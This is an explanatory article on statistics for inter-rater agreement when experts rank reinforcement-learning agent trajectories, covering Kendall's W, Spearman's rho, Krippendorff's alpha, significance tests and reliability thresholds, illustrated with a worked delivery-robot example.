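# Agreement and Disagreement among Experts Who Rank Agent Trajectories

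## What experts' rankings of trajectories are meant to reveal

Many tasks given to robots and software agents have no agreed score. A delivery robot should arrive soon without frightening pedestrians, but nobody has a formula for how much delay is acceptable to avoid frightening one. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards, researchers often show people recordings of the agent at work and ask which runs were better. They use the answers either to estimate a score and train the agent on it, or to check whether an existing score ranks the runs as people do.

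In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), two annotators independently chose the better agent run in each pair, and they agreed far more often than they would have by chance. Their agreement is a little less impressive because the researchers built each pair from a high-scoring run and a lower-ranked one, and dropped the pairs on which their automated judges were inconsistent. *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025) merges the pairwise choices of four people experienced in data science and visualization into one consensus ranking and measures automated judges against it. When runs are closer in quality, or raters care about different things, people disagree, and it is not obvious what a consensus ranking measures.

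### Orders and numbers

A trajectory is the recorded sequence of an agent's states and actions in one run. A state is a description of the situation at one step, such as a robot's position and whether it is still carrying a parcel. A rater is anyone who ranks or compares trajectories, and an expert is a rater with special competence in the task, though not necessarily in machine learning. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) describes a division of labour in which a domain expert knows what good performance looks like and a practitioner has to turn that knowledge into a reward function.

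In a pairwise comparison, the rater picks the better of two trajectories. In a ranking, the rater orders a whole set, with rank 1 for the best, so ranking five trajectories answers ten pairwise comparisons. Two trajectories tie when the rater judges them equally good. *A Theoretical Perspective on Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) distinguishes ties from incomparability, where neither trajectory is better but they are not equally good either. If a questionnaire has a single "can't tell" button for both cases, the responses don't show which one the rater meant.

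A utility function assigns a number to each trajectory. It represents a rater's ranking if, for every pair, u(X) ≥ u(Y) exactly when the rater places X at least as high as Y, so tied trajectories get equal numbers. Such a function is trivial to find for a complete ranking, because we can give the last trajectory 1, the next one up 2, and so on. This works even for a ranking that a bored rater filled in at random, so finding a utility function that fits is no evidence that the rater had one in mind. Separate pairwise comparisons are a harder test, since a rater can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and no utility function can represent those preferences.

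All numbers that preserve the order of a ranking fit it equally well, so 900, 4 and −12 fit as well as 3, 2 and 1. As Drago and colleagues point out, preferences show only that one trajectory is better than another, whereas a utility function has to encode how much better. The size of the difference matters when outcomes are uncertain. Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car for which a safe trip is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. If the car drives safely nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time, driving earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, which is better than staying parked. If a crash is worth −200 instead, the ranking of the three trajectories is unchanged, but driving earns −11 on average, so the car should stay parked.

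An expert's ranking of trajectories gives only their order. To learn how much better the expert considers one trajectory than another, a researcher also has to ask about gambles over trajectories. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) restates von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that if a person's preferences over gambles satisfy four axioms, those preferences determine a utility function, up to the choice of unit and zero point, and the person ranks gambles by their average utility.

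### Whole runs and single steps

Reinforcement learning normally uses a reward function, which gives a number to each step, rather than a utility function over whole trajectories. A trajectory's score is the sum of these numbers, often with a discount on later steps. The reward is usually Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action. Every Markov reward defines a utility function over trajectories, but not every utility function over trajectories can be expressed as a Markov reward.

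Suppose a robot makes a trip in two legs that meet at a junction, and can take each leg by road or by pavement. A rater who prefers the robot to stick to one or the other ranks road–road and pavement–pavement above both mixed trips. A single number per trajectory can represent this ranking, with 1 for the consistent trips and 0 for the mixed ones. A Markov reward, which scores each leg separately, cannot. Road–road ranks above road–pavement, and the first leg is the same in both, so the second leg must earn more by road. But pavement–pavement also ranks above pavement–road, so the second leg must earn more by pavement. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give an example of the same form, in which the preferred last state depends on which state the agent passed through earlier.

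In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that some orderings of trajectories match no Markov reward. They also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a matching reward or reports that none exists. When they generated random tasks in small environments, they found that in nearly every setting some of the tasks had no matching reward. Those tasks were sets of acceptable policies (rules for choosing actions), not rankings of trajectories, so the experiment does not show how often a real expert's ranking would match no Markov reward.

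Some of these failures come from how the state is described. If the state at the junction records how the robot arrived, a reward per leg can fit the consistent trips after all, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) cites a procedure of this kind that resolves one of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples. Other failures can come from combining objectives. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) shows that this can require a reward that depends on the past even when each objective is Markov by itself, and experts who judge whole runs usually weigh several objectives. So when no step-by-step reward fits a set of rankings, a utility function over whole trajectories may still fit them.

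A rater who prefers one whole run to another has not said which of the many steps made the difference. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) accepts this harder credit assignment problem in exchange for a more principled way to simulate human feedback.

### What the rater is asked

A researcher can ask a rater which trajectory is better, or which trajectory better serves the goal that the agent seems to pursue. The two questions can have opposite answers. If a robot's runs all look like attempts to arrive first whatever else happens, then the run in which it shoves through a crowd and arrives earliest serves that goal best, but a rater who is judging which run is better may put it last. If the instructions don't specify which question to answer and half the panel answers each one, the raters will disagree even if they share the same values.

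Even the question of which trajectory is better is ambiguous. According to *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), people find it hard to say which of two trajectories they prefer because the answer often depends on the axis of comparison, so its method lets annotators name their own axes. Less obviously, "better" can refer to the outcome or to the decisions. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) shows two short segments with the same total reward, −2, and expects readers to prefer the one with better moves.

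Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested how easily people switch between these standards. They taught every participant the same scoring rules for a delivery vehicle on a grid: −1 for each move, +1 for a coin and +50 for reaching the destination. Participants then compared pairs of short segments. One group saw each segment's total reward, another saw its regret (how far its moves fell short of the best available ones), and a control group saw neither. Participants' answers shifted towards the quantity they were shown, although nobody had told them to use it. In a further experiment, changing only the wording of the question also shifted answers, though not significantly in every setting. The reward was fixed and known throughout, so two raters can disagree without valuing different things. The problem is smaller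 for whole runs, because total reward and regret put two runs in the same order if both have the same start, both reach an end state and chance plays no part.

When raters judge what an agent's goal is, there may be a fact about the agent that they can get wrong. In a simulator, the designers choose the agent's goal, so a rater who names a different one has made a mistake. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) trains a model to infer goals under these conditions, and notes that the early part of a trajectory fits several explanations. It also concedes that if the behaviour does not have the structure of beliefs and desires, the things to infer are not well defined.

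Outside the simulator, the status of such facts is less clear. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases a measure on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that it is right to ascribe a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict its behaviour. If a mouse moves towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time, the hypothesis that it wants the cheese predicts its moves better than a coin flip does, by 0.19 on a logarithmic scale. For a mouse that always moves towards the cheese, the figure is 0.69. The measure gives the degree to which the mouse pursues a stated goal, whereas a rater who faces the goal question must first decide what the goal is.

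Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, in part because goals can be described at different levels of detail. A player who is trying to win a tennis match and one who is trying to win it by a certain margin may behave alike for a long time. The objection also applies to rankings, since two experts who assume different levels of detail can order the same runs differently. It is weaker when someone deliberately built the goal into the agent.

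Researchers dispute whether one trajectory can be better than another in any sense beyond the raters' own preferences. When the task sets a standard, such as that the parcel must arrive, a rater's answer can plainly be wrong. Beyond such standards, researchers usually assume that the answers reflect a hidden utility with some error, though Drago and colleagues decline to make this assumption. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, drawing on earlier work with language models, suggest treating such judgements as survey measurements rather than observations of stable preferences.

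### Comparing two rankings

An invented example will serve from here on. Four raters answer the quality question about five trajectories of a delivery robot, A to E, and give them these ranks:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Rater 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Rater 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Rater 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Rater 4's order, written out, is C, A, D, B, E.

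Spearman's rho measures how far each trajectory moves between two rankings. With d for the difference between the two ranks of a trajectory and n for the number of trajectories, and with no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

For raters 1 and 4 the differences are −1, −2, 2, 1 and 0. Their squares add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/120 = 0.5.

Kendall's tau counts pairs. A pair is concordant if both raters put the same trajectory ahead and discordant if they do not, and without ties

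τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (all pairs).

Raters 1 and 4 disagree on the order of three pairs (A and C, B and C, and B and D) and agree on the other seven, so τ = (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. Both coefficients are 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, and average 0 for unrelated ones.

Rho squares the differences in rank, so large differences affect it more. Raters 3 and 4 also disagree on three pairs of trajectories, so their tau is again 0.4, but only one trajectory differs by two places in their rankings, and their rho is 0.6. Raters 1 and 2 agree most (ρ = 0.9, τ = 0.8), and raters 2 and 4 agree least (ρ = 0.3, τ = 0.2).

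A version of the coefficient called tau-b corrects for ties. Muslimani and colleagues use it to compare a person's ranking with that of a reward function. It divides the same numerator by √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)), where P and Q are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, and X and Y are the numbers of pairs tied only in the first ranking and only in the second. If rater 1 had tied D and E, the coefficient for raters 1 and 2 would be (8 − 1)/√(10 × 9), or about 0.74 instead of 0.8.

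With only five trajectories, two rankings can easily be similar by chance. Of the 120 possible orders, 29 differ from rater 1's on three pairs or fewer, so a random order would match rater 1 at least as well as rater 4 does about a quarter of the time. Coefficients such as Kendall's W and Krippendorff's alpha measure agreement among all the raters at once.

### Three explanations of disagreement

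All four raters rank A and C above D and E, and B above E. They disagree on the other five pairs. The split is most even between B and C, with raters 1 and 2 preferring B and raters 3 and 4 preferring C.

Perhaps the rankings reflect one utility function plus noise, meaning variation that would change if the same raters judged the same trajectories again. B and C would then be close in utility, and the two-two split would be an accident that more judgements would resolve. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for automated judges of computer-use agents, treats disagreement in a similar way. Three annotators label each trajectory independently, and any disagreement goes to a further review that settles on one verdict. A single right answer is more plausible there because the verdict is about whether the agent did its task.

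The raters may instead have different utility functions. Say B was the faster run and C kept farther from pedestrians. Raters 1 and 2 may consistently care more about speed, and raters 3 and 4 more about distance. A pooled ranking would then describe a compromise that no one on the panel holds. For this reason, *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), which collects people's choices among possible robot actions, does not count differences between participants as annotation disagreement. It checks for error by seeing whether the same participant gives the same answer again.

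The remaining possibility is that no utility function underlies the judgements, however many a researcher collects. A rater may find B and C incomparable and put one first only because the form requires an order. Or the rater's separate comparisons may run in a cycle that the ranking format hides. Drago and colleagues allow for incomparability by modelling preferences as a partial order, in which some pairs have no ranking. They remark that existing work overlooks such pairs, although they are common in human judgements. The table cannot show incomparability or cycles, because each row is a complete ranking and some utility function fits any complete ranking. The explanations can also all be true at once if there are two groups of raters who value different things, some noise in both groups, and a few pairs on which nobody has a preference.

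## Measuring concordance with Kendall's W

Rho and tau compare two raters at a time, so a panel of four gives six values of each. In *The Problem of m Rankings* (1939), Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed a single coefficient for the whole panel, now called Kendall's W. It is based on the sum of the ranks that each trajectory receives. If the raters agree, good trajectories get low ranks from everyone and bad ones get high ranks, so the totals are far apart. The totals are closer together when raters disagree, because high and low ranks cancel out.

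### From rank sums to W

Suppose m raters each rank n trajectories, and call the total of the ranks that trajectory j receives its rank sum, Rj. The rank sums always average m(n + 1)/2, because every rater hands out the same set of ranks. Their spread around that average is

S = Σ (Rj − m(n + 1)/2)².

In the delivery robot example, the rank sums of A to E are 6, 10, 9, 16 and 19, which average 12. The deviations are −6, −2, −3, 4 and 7, so S = 36 + 4 + 9 + 16 + 49 = 114.

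Whether 114 is a lot depends on how large S could have been. If all the raters agreed, the best trajectory would have a rank sum of m, the next 2m, and so on up to nm. The squared deviations of the ranks 1 to n add up to (n³ − n)/12, and multiplying every rank by m multiplies that by m². The largest possible S is therefore m²(n³ − n)/12, and W is the actual S as a share of it:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)).

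For four raters and five trajectories the maximum is 160, so W = 114/160, or about 0.71.

Tied trajectories share the average of the places they take up, so a rater who ties D and E for fourth place gives each of them 4.5. Ties reduce the largest spread that the rank sums can reach, and the formula has to allow for this. Each group of t tied trajectories in one rater's ranking contributes t³ − t, and T is the total of these contributions over all raters. Then

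W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n) − mT).

Suppose all four raters put A, B and C first, second and third and tied D and E. Their rankings are identical, but the uncorrected formula gives 0.95. Each rater's tie adds 2³ − 2 = 6 to T, so T = 24 and the corrected W is 1. A single tie makes little difference. If only rater 1 had tied D and E, W would be 0.706 with the correction and 0.697 without it. Shared ranks make sense for trajectories that a rater finds equally good, but they are a workaround for incomparable ones, since computing W requires a rank for every trajectory.

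### The link to Spearman's rho

W turns out to be the average of the pairwise rhos on a different scale. To see this, write each rank as its deviation from the middle rank, so that rater 1's ranks become −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. S is then the sum, over trajectories, of the squared total of the raters' deviations. Expanding the square gives each rater's deviations multiplied by themselves, which add up to (n³ − n)/12 per rater, or 10 here. It also gives the products of different raters' deviations. For any two raters these add up to rho times the same 10, and each pair of raters appears twice. In the example,

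S = 4 × 10 + 2 × 10 × (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.6) = 40 + 74 = 114.

With r for the mean rho over all pairs of raters, dividing by the maximum gives

W = ((m − 1)r + 1) / m.

Here r is 0.62, and (3 × 0.617 + 1)/4 is again 0.71.

Unrelated rankings have a mean rho of 0 on average, so their W averages 1/m, which is 0.5 for two raters, 0.25 for four and 0.05 for twenty. Comparing W between panels of different sizes is therefore misleading. A W of 0.71 corresponds to a mean rho of about 0.42 in a panel of two, 0.62 in a panel of four and 0.70 in a panel of twenty. Converting W back to mean rho with r = (mW − 1)/(m − 1) makes the comparison fairer, because it subtracts the chance level and rescales the result so that full agreement is still 1. Krippendorff's alpha already corrects for chance.

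W is 0 only when all the rank sums are equal, as when two of four raters use one order and the other two use its exact reverse. A W of 0 therefore does not indicate random answers.

The four annotators in *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* judged sets of five reports, so their W has the same chance level as the example. To check that their consensus ranking was reliable, the researchers computed W for six such sets and got values from 0.51 to 0.65. These correspond to a mean rho of only 0.35 to 0.53, although they sound like moderate to good agreement.

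### Testing against chance

With only a few raters and trajectories, a fairly high W can be luck. The usual check is the Friedman test, which asks how often raters would agree this well if each of them picked an order at random, independently of the others. It compares

χ² = m(n − 1)W

with a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For the example, χ² = 4 × 4 × 0.7125 = 11.4 on 4 degrees of freedom, and p is about 0.02.

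The chi-square distribution is only an approximation, and it becomes accurate as the number of raters grows. For a small panel, its upper tail is too long. With four raters and five trajectories, the statistic can't exceed m(n − 1) = 16, while a chi-square variable has no upper limit. The statistic's variance under random ranking is also smaller, at 6 instead of 8. The test therefore overestimates how often chance produces a high W and misses some real agreement.

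A permutation test avoids the chi-square approximation. It shuffles each rater's ranks independently, recomputes W, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of W values, including the observed one, that are at least as high as the observed W. In the example, a computer can check every case, because with rater 1's order fixed, there are only 120³ = 1,728,000 combinations of the other three raters' orders. Fewer than 1% of these give a W of 0.71 or more, so this test gives stronger evidence of agreement than the chi-square test does.

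Legendre (2005), in *Species Associations*, compared the two tests on simulated panels of 2 to 30 unrelated judges ranking 5 to 100 objects. At the 5% level, a sound test should give a significant result for 5% of such panels. The permutation test did, but the chi-square test gave too few significant results when there were fewer than 20 judges, however many objects they ranked. Textbooks had recommended exact tables only for seven objects or fewer. Most expert panels have fewer than 20 members, so the permutation test is the better default. Three of the six values in *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (0.51, 0.54 and 0.59) are not significant at the 5% level on the chi-square test, but 0.59 is so close that it could well be significant on an exact test.

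A significant W shows only that there is some agreement among the raters. In Legendre's main example, the judges are 35 species of mite, which rank 70 soil cores by how abundant each species is in them. W was 0.07 and p was 0.0001, the lowest value possible with the 9,999 shuffles he used. But a W of 0.07 among 35 judges corresponds to a mean rho of about 0.04, so the rankings of two species picked at random were, on average, almost uncorrelated. With enough raters or trajectories, even very weak agreement becomes significant. Legendre quotes an older textbook's claim that a high or significant W means the judges apply essentially the same standard. He rejects that claim for a significant W, because the test can be significant when only some of the judges agree with some of the others.

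### Finding a dissenter

The simplest way to see whether one rater is lowering W is to leave each rater out in turn and recompute the agreement among the rest. In the example this gives:

| Rater left out | Mean rho of that rater with the others | Mean rho among the remaining three | W of the remaining three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
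| 4 | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

Rater 4, who ranked C first and B fourth, stands out from the others. Removing rater 4 raises the mean rho from 0.62 to 0.77. Mean rho is better than W for this comparison because the chance level of W rises from 1/4 to 1/3 when one of the four raters is removed. For example, removing rater 3 leaves W unchanged at 0.71 but lowers the mean rho to 0.57.

Legendre tests each judge slightly differently, keeping the whole panel but shuffling only that judge's ranks. If the judge agrees with the others, shuffling will usually lower W; otherwise it will make little difference. In a small example, four mite species serve as the judges and rank ten sites, with a W of 0.44. Species 23 had a mean rho of −0.17 with the other three, and about 71% of the shuffles of its ranks gave a W at least as high as the original. Leaving it out raises W to about 0.78. The example also shows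 that the chi-square approximation can miss agreement that the permutation test detects. For all four species, the permutation test gave p = 0.045, but the chi-square statistic was 15.9, below the 16.9 required for significance at the 5% level.

The test is inconclusive for rater 4. Of the 120 orders that rater 4 could have given, 23 agree with the other three raters at least as well as the real one does, so p is 0.19. The p-values for raters 1, 2 and 3 are 0.03, 0.10 and 0.08, and none of the four is significant after a correction for running four tests. Five trajectories are too few to determine which raters agree with the others.

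A non-significant result for one judge may just mean that there were too few trajectories, so Legendre goes too far when he concludes from it that the judge differs from most or all of the others. In his own data, species 13 failed the test on ten sites (p = 0.08) but passed it easily on all 70, when he tested it among the 24 species of its group. Even a rater who clearly dissents is not necessarily a bad rater. If rater 4 was the only one to notice that B nearly hit a cyclist, removing rater 4 would raise W and make the pooled ranking worse.

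### When raters saw different trajectories

Ranking a long list is tiring, so researchers often give each rater only part of it. If the design is balanced, W survives with one change. Suppose each rater ranks the same number of trajectories, each trajectory comes up equally often, and every pair of trajectories appears together in exactly λ raters' lists. Under full agreement the rank sums then lie λ apart instead of m apart, so λ takes the place of m in the formula:

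W = 12S / (λ²(n³ − n)).

Ten raters could each rank a different three of the five trajectories, for example, and every pair would then appear in three lists.

Randomly assigned pairwise comparisons are harder to deal with. In *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement*, Kronfeld, Gogawale and colleagues (2026) had five students compare short texts that a language model had written to rebut pro-Russian claims about the war in Ukraine. Each claim had 130 texts, which made 8,385 possible pairs. Each student judged 170 of them, and no two students saw the same pair, so it was impossible to count how often they agreed.

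The researchers first fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each student's choices. The model gives every text a score, and the larger the gap between two scores, the more likely the student is to choose the higher-scoring text. For each student, they then used these scores to rank the 89 to 95 texts that all five students had seen, and computed W from the five rankings. W averaged 0.38 for persuasiveness, 0.37 for how strongly a text evoked emotion, 0.24 for how likely people were to share it, and 0.33 overall. With five raters, the chance level is 0.2, so the overall figure corresponds to a mean rho of about 0.16, and the figure for sharing to about 0.05. Shuffling the rankings showed that W was above chance in eight of the nine combinations of claim and question.

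Kronfeld and colleagues argue that 0.33 is a lower bound on the true agreement because each student saw a given text only two or three times, which makes the scores imprecise and lowers their correlation relative to that of the underlying preferences. This is plausible on average if different students' errors are independent. In 11 of 45 cases, a student's choices did not fit that student's own ranking significantly better than shuffled choices would, which suggests that the data per student were sparse and supports their argument. But "lower bound" is too strong, because a single estimate can also be too high by chance, and they did not measure the effect. They could have simulated five raters who share one ranking, given each of them 170 random pairs, and computed W with the same procedure. Without such a check, we can't tell how much of the shortfall from perfect agreement comes from sparse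 data and how much from real differences in the students' preferences.

Fitting scores also forces each rater's choices into a single order, which removes any cycles in them before W is computed. Kendall had a separate measure for cycles.

### Different disagreements with the same W

Since W depends only on the rank sums, panels that disagree about different things can have the same value. Suppose four raters rank runs A to E and agree on everything except first place, where two put A ahead of B and two put B ahead of A. Their W is 0.95. If they instead agree on the top three and split evenly over whether D or E is worst, W is again 0.95. A researcher who wants to know which run was best gets a unanimous answer from the second panel but only a tie between A and B from the first.

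W is also the same whether disagreement is scattered or organised. Here are two panels of six raters, with each order written from best to worst:

| | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | A, B, C, D, E | A, B, C, D, E |
| Rater 2 | A, B, C, D, E | A, C, B, D, E |
| Rater 3 | A, B, C, D, E | B, A, C, D, E |
| Rater 4 | C, B, A, D, E | B, C, A, D, E |
| Rater 5 | C, B, A, D, E | C, A, B, D, E |
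| Rater 6 | C, B, A, D, E | C, B, A, D, E |

Both panels have rank sums of 12, 12, 12, 24 and 30, and a W of 0.8. The first panel consists of two groups of three raters, with identical rankings within each group and the top three reversed between groups. In the second panel, each of the six possible orders of A, B and C appears once. The panels differ in their pairwise rhos, which are all either 1 or 0.6 in the first. In the second, each rater has a rho of 0.9 with two of the others, 0.7 with two more and 0.6 with the last, so the panel does not divide into distinct groups. The first pattern suggests groups with different utility functions, although with so few raters it could arise by chance.

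Testing raters one at a time does not reveal such groups either. Legendre simulated 25 judges, including two groups of ten whose members agreed with each other but not with the other group. His test correctly identified nearly all twenty as agreeing with at least one other judge, but it could not tell the two groups apart. He therefore recommends clustering judges by their correlations before testing them or pooling their rankings.

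The 35 mite species fell into two groups, with W values of 0.31 and 0.29. Legendre found that soil and vegetation explained only 13% of the variation in the total abundance of all 35 species, but 73% for the 20 species in the larger group that agreed with one another.

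## Measuring agreement beyond chance with Krippendorff's alpha

Kendall's W needs complete or balanced rankings, and its chance level depends on the size of the panel. The communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff developed a coefficient with neither restriction. He meant it for content analysis, in which trained coders read newspaper articles or other texts and sort them into categories. Krippendorff's alpha is

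α = 1 − Do / De,

where Do is the observed disagreement between the values that different raters give to the same trajectory, and De is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if the raters agree perfectly and about 0 if their values have nothing to do with the trajectories. It is negative if they disagree more than chance would predict.

### Observed and expected disagreement

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) builds both terms from pairs of values. In the delivery robot example, trajectory A has the ranks 1, 2, 1 and 2. These four ranks make six pairs, whose squared differences add up to 4. The totals for B, C, D and E are 20, 11, 8 and 3. The sum for all five trajectories is 46 over 30 pairs, so Do = 46/30, or about 1.53.

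To compute De, we pool all 20 ranks, ignoring which trajectory each one belongs to. The pool contains 190 pairs, whose squared differences add up to 800, so De = 800/190, or about 4.21. Then α = 1 − 1.53/4.21 = 0.64.

The squared difference is called the interval difference function. It treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which may be wrong for ordered categories such as "poor", "fair" and "good". The ordinal difference function instead measures the distance between two values c and k by how many of the raters' answers lie between them:

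δ² = (nc/2 + nc+1 + … + nk−1 + nk/2)²,

where ng is the number of times that raters used the value g. In complete rankings without ties, raters use every rank exactly m times, so the bracket is just m(k − c). Every squared difference is then m² times as large as before (16 times in the example), in Do and De alike, and the factor cancels. The ordinal and interval versions of alpha therefore coincide for such rankings.

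For graded scores, alpha can vary with the choice of difference function. In a worked example with five possible values, Krippendorff gets 0.82 with the ordinal function and 0.85 with the interval function. Most of the disagreements in that example are between neighbouring values, and the nominal function gives only 0.74 because it counts any two different values as equally far apart.

### Missing ratings

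When some ratings are missing, trajectories have different numbers of pairs. If a trajectory has mu ratings, each of its pairs gets a weight of 1/(mu − 1), so that every rating counts equally. A trajectory with a single rating has no pairs and drops out of both Do and De. Krippendorff's example has four observers and 12 units, with 41 of the 48 possible values present. One value is alone in its unit, which leaves 40 that can be paired.

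Alpha can be calculated even if each rater scores only some of the items, which is convenient for large collections. In *MPJudge* (2025), a different set of five experts, from a pool of 30, scored each pairing of a painting with a piece of music, and alpha was 0.86. In *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (2016), Zapf, Castell and colleagues randomly deleted up to half of the ratings from simulated data sets, and the average alpha stayed within 1% of its true value. This result may not hold when ratings are missing for a reason, for example because raters skip the runs they find hard to judge.

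Ranks cause a different problem, because a trajectory's rank depends on what else is on the list. Suppose two raters both prefer A to B, B to C, and so on down to E, but the second never sees A. The first rater gives B rank 2 and the second gives it rank 1, and their ranks for C, D and E also differ by one. The raters agree on the order of everything they both saw, yet ordinal alpha is 0.73. When raters have ranked different subsets, it is better to compare each pair of raters on the trajectories they share.

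### How alpha relates to W

Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, show that alpha with squared differences is one minus a ratio of variances, the variance within items divided by the total variance. For complete rankings without ties, this leads directly to W. W is the share of the ranks' squared deviations from their mean that comes from differences between trajectories, so 1 − W is the share within trajectories. To get variances, we divide the sum within trajectories by n(m − 1) and the total by mn − 1, which gives

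α = 1 − (1 − W)(mn − 1) / (n(m − 1)).

The mean rho, r, satisfies 1 − r = m(1 − W)/(m − 1). Substituting this gives

α = r + (1 − W) / (n(m − 1)).

In the example, alpha is 0.617 + 0.2875/15 = 0.636. The second term shrinks as the number of trajectories grows, and would be only 0.005 with 20 trajectories and the same W. For complete rankings, alpha is therefore very nearly the mean Spearman correlation. On short lists the two are only close, even for two raters without ties, a case in which Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, call them identical. Raters 1 and 4, for example, have a rho of 0.5 and an alpha of 0.55.

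The second term also means that random rankings have an average alpha of 1/(mn), or 0.05 in the example, rather than zero. This happens because De includes pairs of ranks from the same rater. Those ranks always differ, so De is slightly larger than the disagreement between unrelated raters.

The four robot rankings have a W of 0.71, which is significant at the 5% level, and an alpha of 0.64, which is below the customary minimum of 0.667. Hayes and Krippendorff consider a test against chance irrelevant to reliability. In their view, researchers should ask whether the shortfall from perfect agreement is small enough to tolerate.

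### Where 0.667 and 0.800 come from

By convention, an alpha above 0.800 is good enough for firm conclusions, and one between 0.667 and 0.800 for tentative ones. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) applies both limits to five judges' scores from 0 to 10, which had an alpha of 0.91. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the upper limit to a remark in Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis. He observed that when reliability was below 0.8, correlations between two variables that coders had recorded tended to be insignificant.

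Researchers who collect rankings of trajectories are rarely looking for such correlations. The limits are still defensible when only one expert judges each run, because alpha then indicates how much the data would change if a different expert had judged the runs, and a low value is a problem. Fixing a limit in advance also makes it harder for researchers to decide later that the agreement was good enough, though it may tempt them to remove dissenters such as rater 4, without whom alpha would be 0.78.

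The case is weaker when researchers average several raters' judgements, because averages are more reliable than single judgements. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.57 for a single annotator's grade but a reliability of 0.80 for the panel's mean grade. For the robot panel, the Spearman–Brown formula, mr/(1 + (m − 1)r), gives a reliability of 0.87 for the average ranks. The average ranks of another four raters from the same population should therefore correlate with these at about 0.87. That is good enough for many purposes, even though the individual raters fall short of 0.667.

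Preference judgements also rarely reach the limits. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found an alpha of 0.25 for choices between texts, which it describes as within the usual range for subjective tasks. By the formula above, the rankings in *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* had alphas of 0.38 to 0.56, assuming no ties. Low values can be a problem even when they are common, and we can't tell from a low value alone whether the raters were careless or wanted different things.

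The kind of disagreement matters when training a model on the judgements. Reidsma and Carletta simulated coders who made labelling errors, trained a neural network on their labels, and tested it against both the coders' labels and the true ones. When the errors were random, the network largely ignored them and did better on the true labels than on the coders' labels. When coders overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too. Its score against the coders' labels was misleadingly high, in some cases even when agreement, measured with Cohen's kappa, was above 0.8. They report that alpha, a related coefficient, gives much the same results. By analogy, experts who all favour the smoother-looking video could have an excellent alpha and still teach a reward model the same bias.

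So an alpha of 0.667 is a reasonable standard when each label comes from one expert. For pooled rankings, the reliability of the average is more relevant. Neither figure replaces examining which experts disagree and what they disagree about.

### How uncertain alpha is

Confidence intervals for alpha usually come from the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the data with replacement and recomputes alpha for each. Hayes and Krippendorff draw pairs of judgements. In their example, five observers rated the tone of 40 newspaper articles, with some ratings missing. Alpha was 0.76, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.81.

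That interval is probably too narrow. When Zapf and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 100 units, the intervals typically contained the true alpha only about 60% of the time. Pairs that share a judgement are not independent, and the method keeps De fixed. Drawing whole units instead, each with all its ratings, brought coverage close to 95%.

For the robot panel, the bootstrap draws five trajectories with replacement, each with its four ranks. There are only 3,125 possible draws, and the middle 95% of their interval alphas run from −0.09 to 0.84. The lowest values come from draws made up mostly of A, B and C, whose order the raters disagree about most. The permutation test gave a clearer result because it takes the five trajectories as given. The bootstrap interval is about how alpha would vary with other trajectories, and five are far too few to tell. The interval is also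 only rough, because the ranks in one list depend on each other, and it leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of raters.

### Scores instead of ranks

Many studies ask for a score for each run instead of a ranking. Alpha then also depends on whether the raters use the scale in the same way. Suppose one rater gives runs A to E the scores 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5, and another gives them 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2. They agree on the order and on the gaps between runs, but interval alpha is only 0.05. The ordinal function gives 0.01, because it still compares the scores themselves and not each rater's order.

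Whether this counts as disagreement depends on how the researcher uses the scores. If a run passes with a score of 6 or more, the first rater passes four runs and the second only one. If the researcher only wants to know which runs are better, the difference in severity is irrelevant, and converting each rater's scores to ranks gives an alpha of 1. The conversion can also exaggerate small differences, since scores of 7.1 and 7.0 become a full rank apart. Computing alpha both ways is useful because a large gap between the two values shows that the raters use the scale differently.

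### Many tasks, each with its own trajectories

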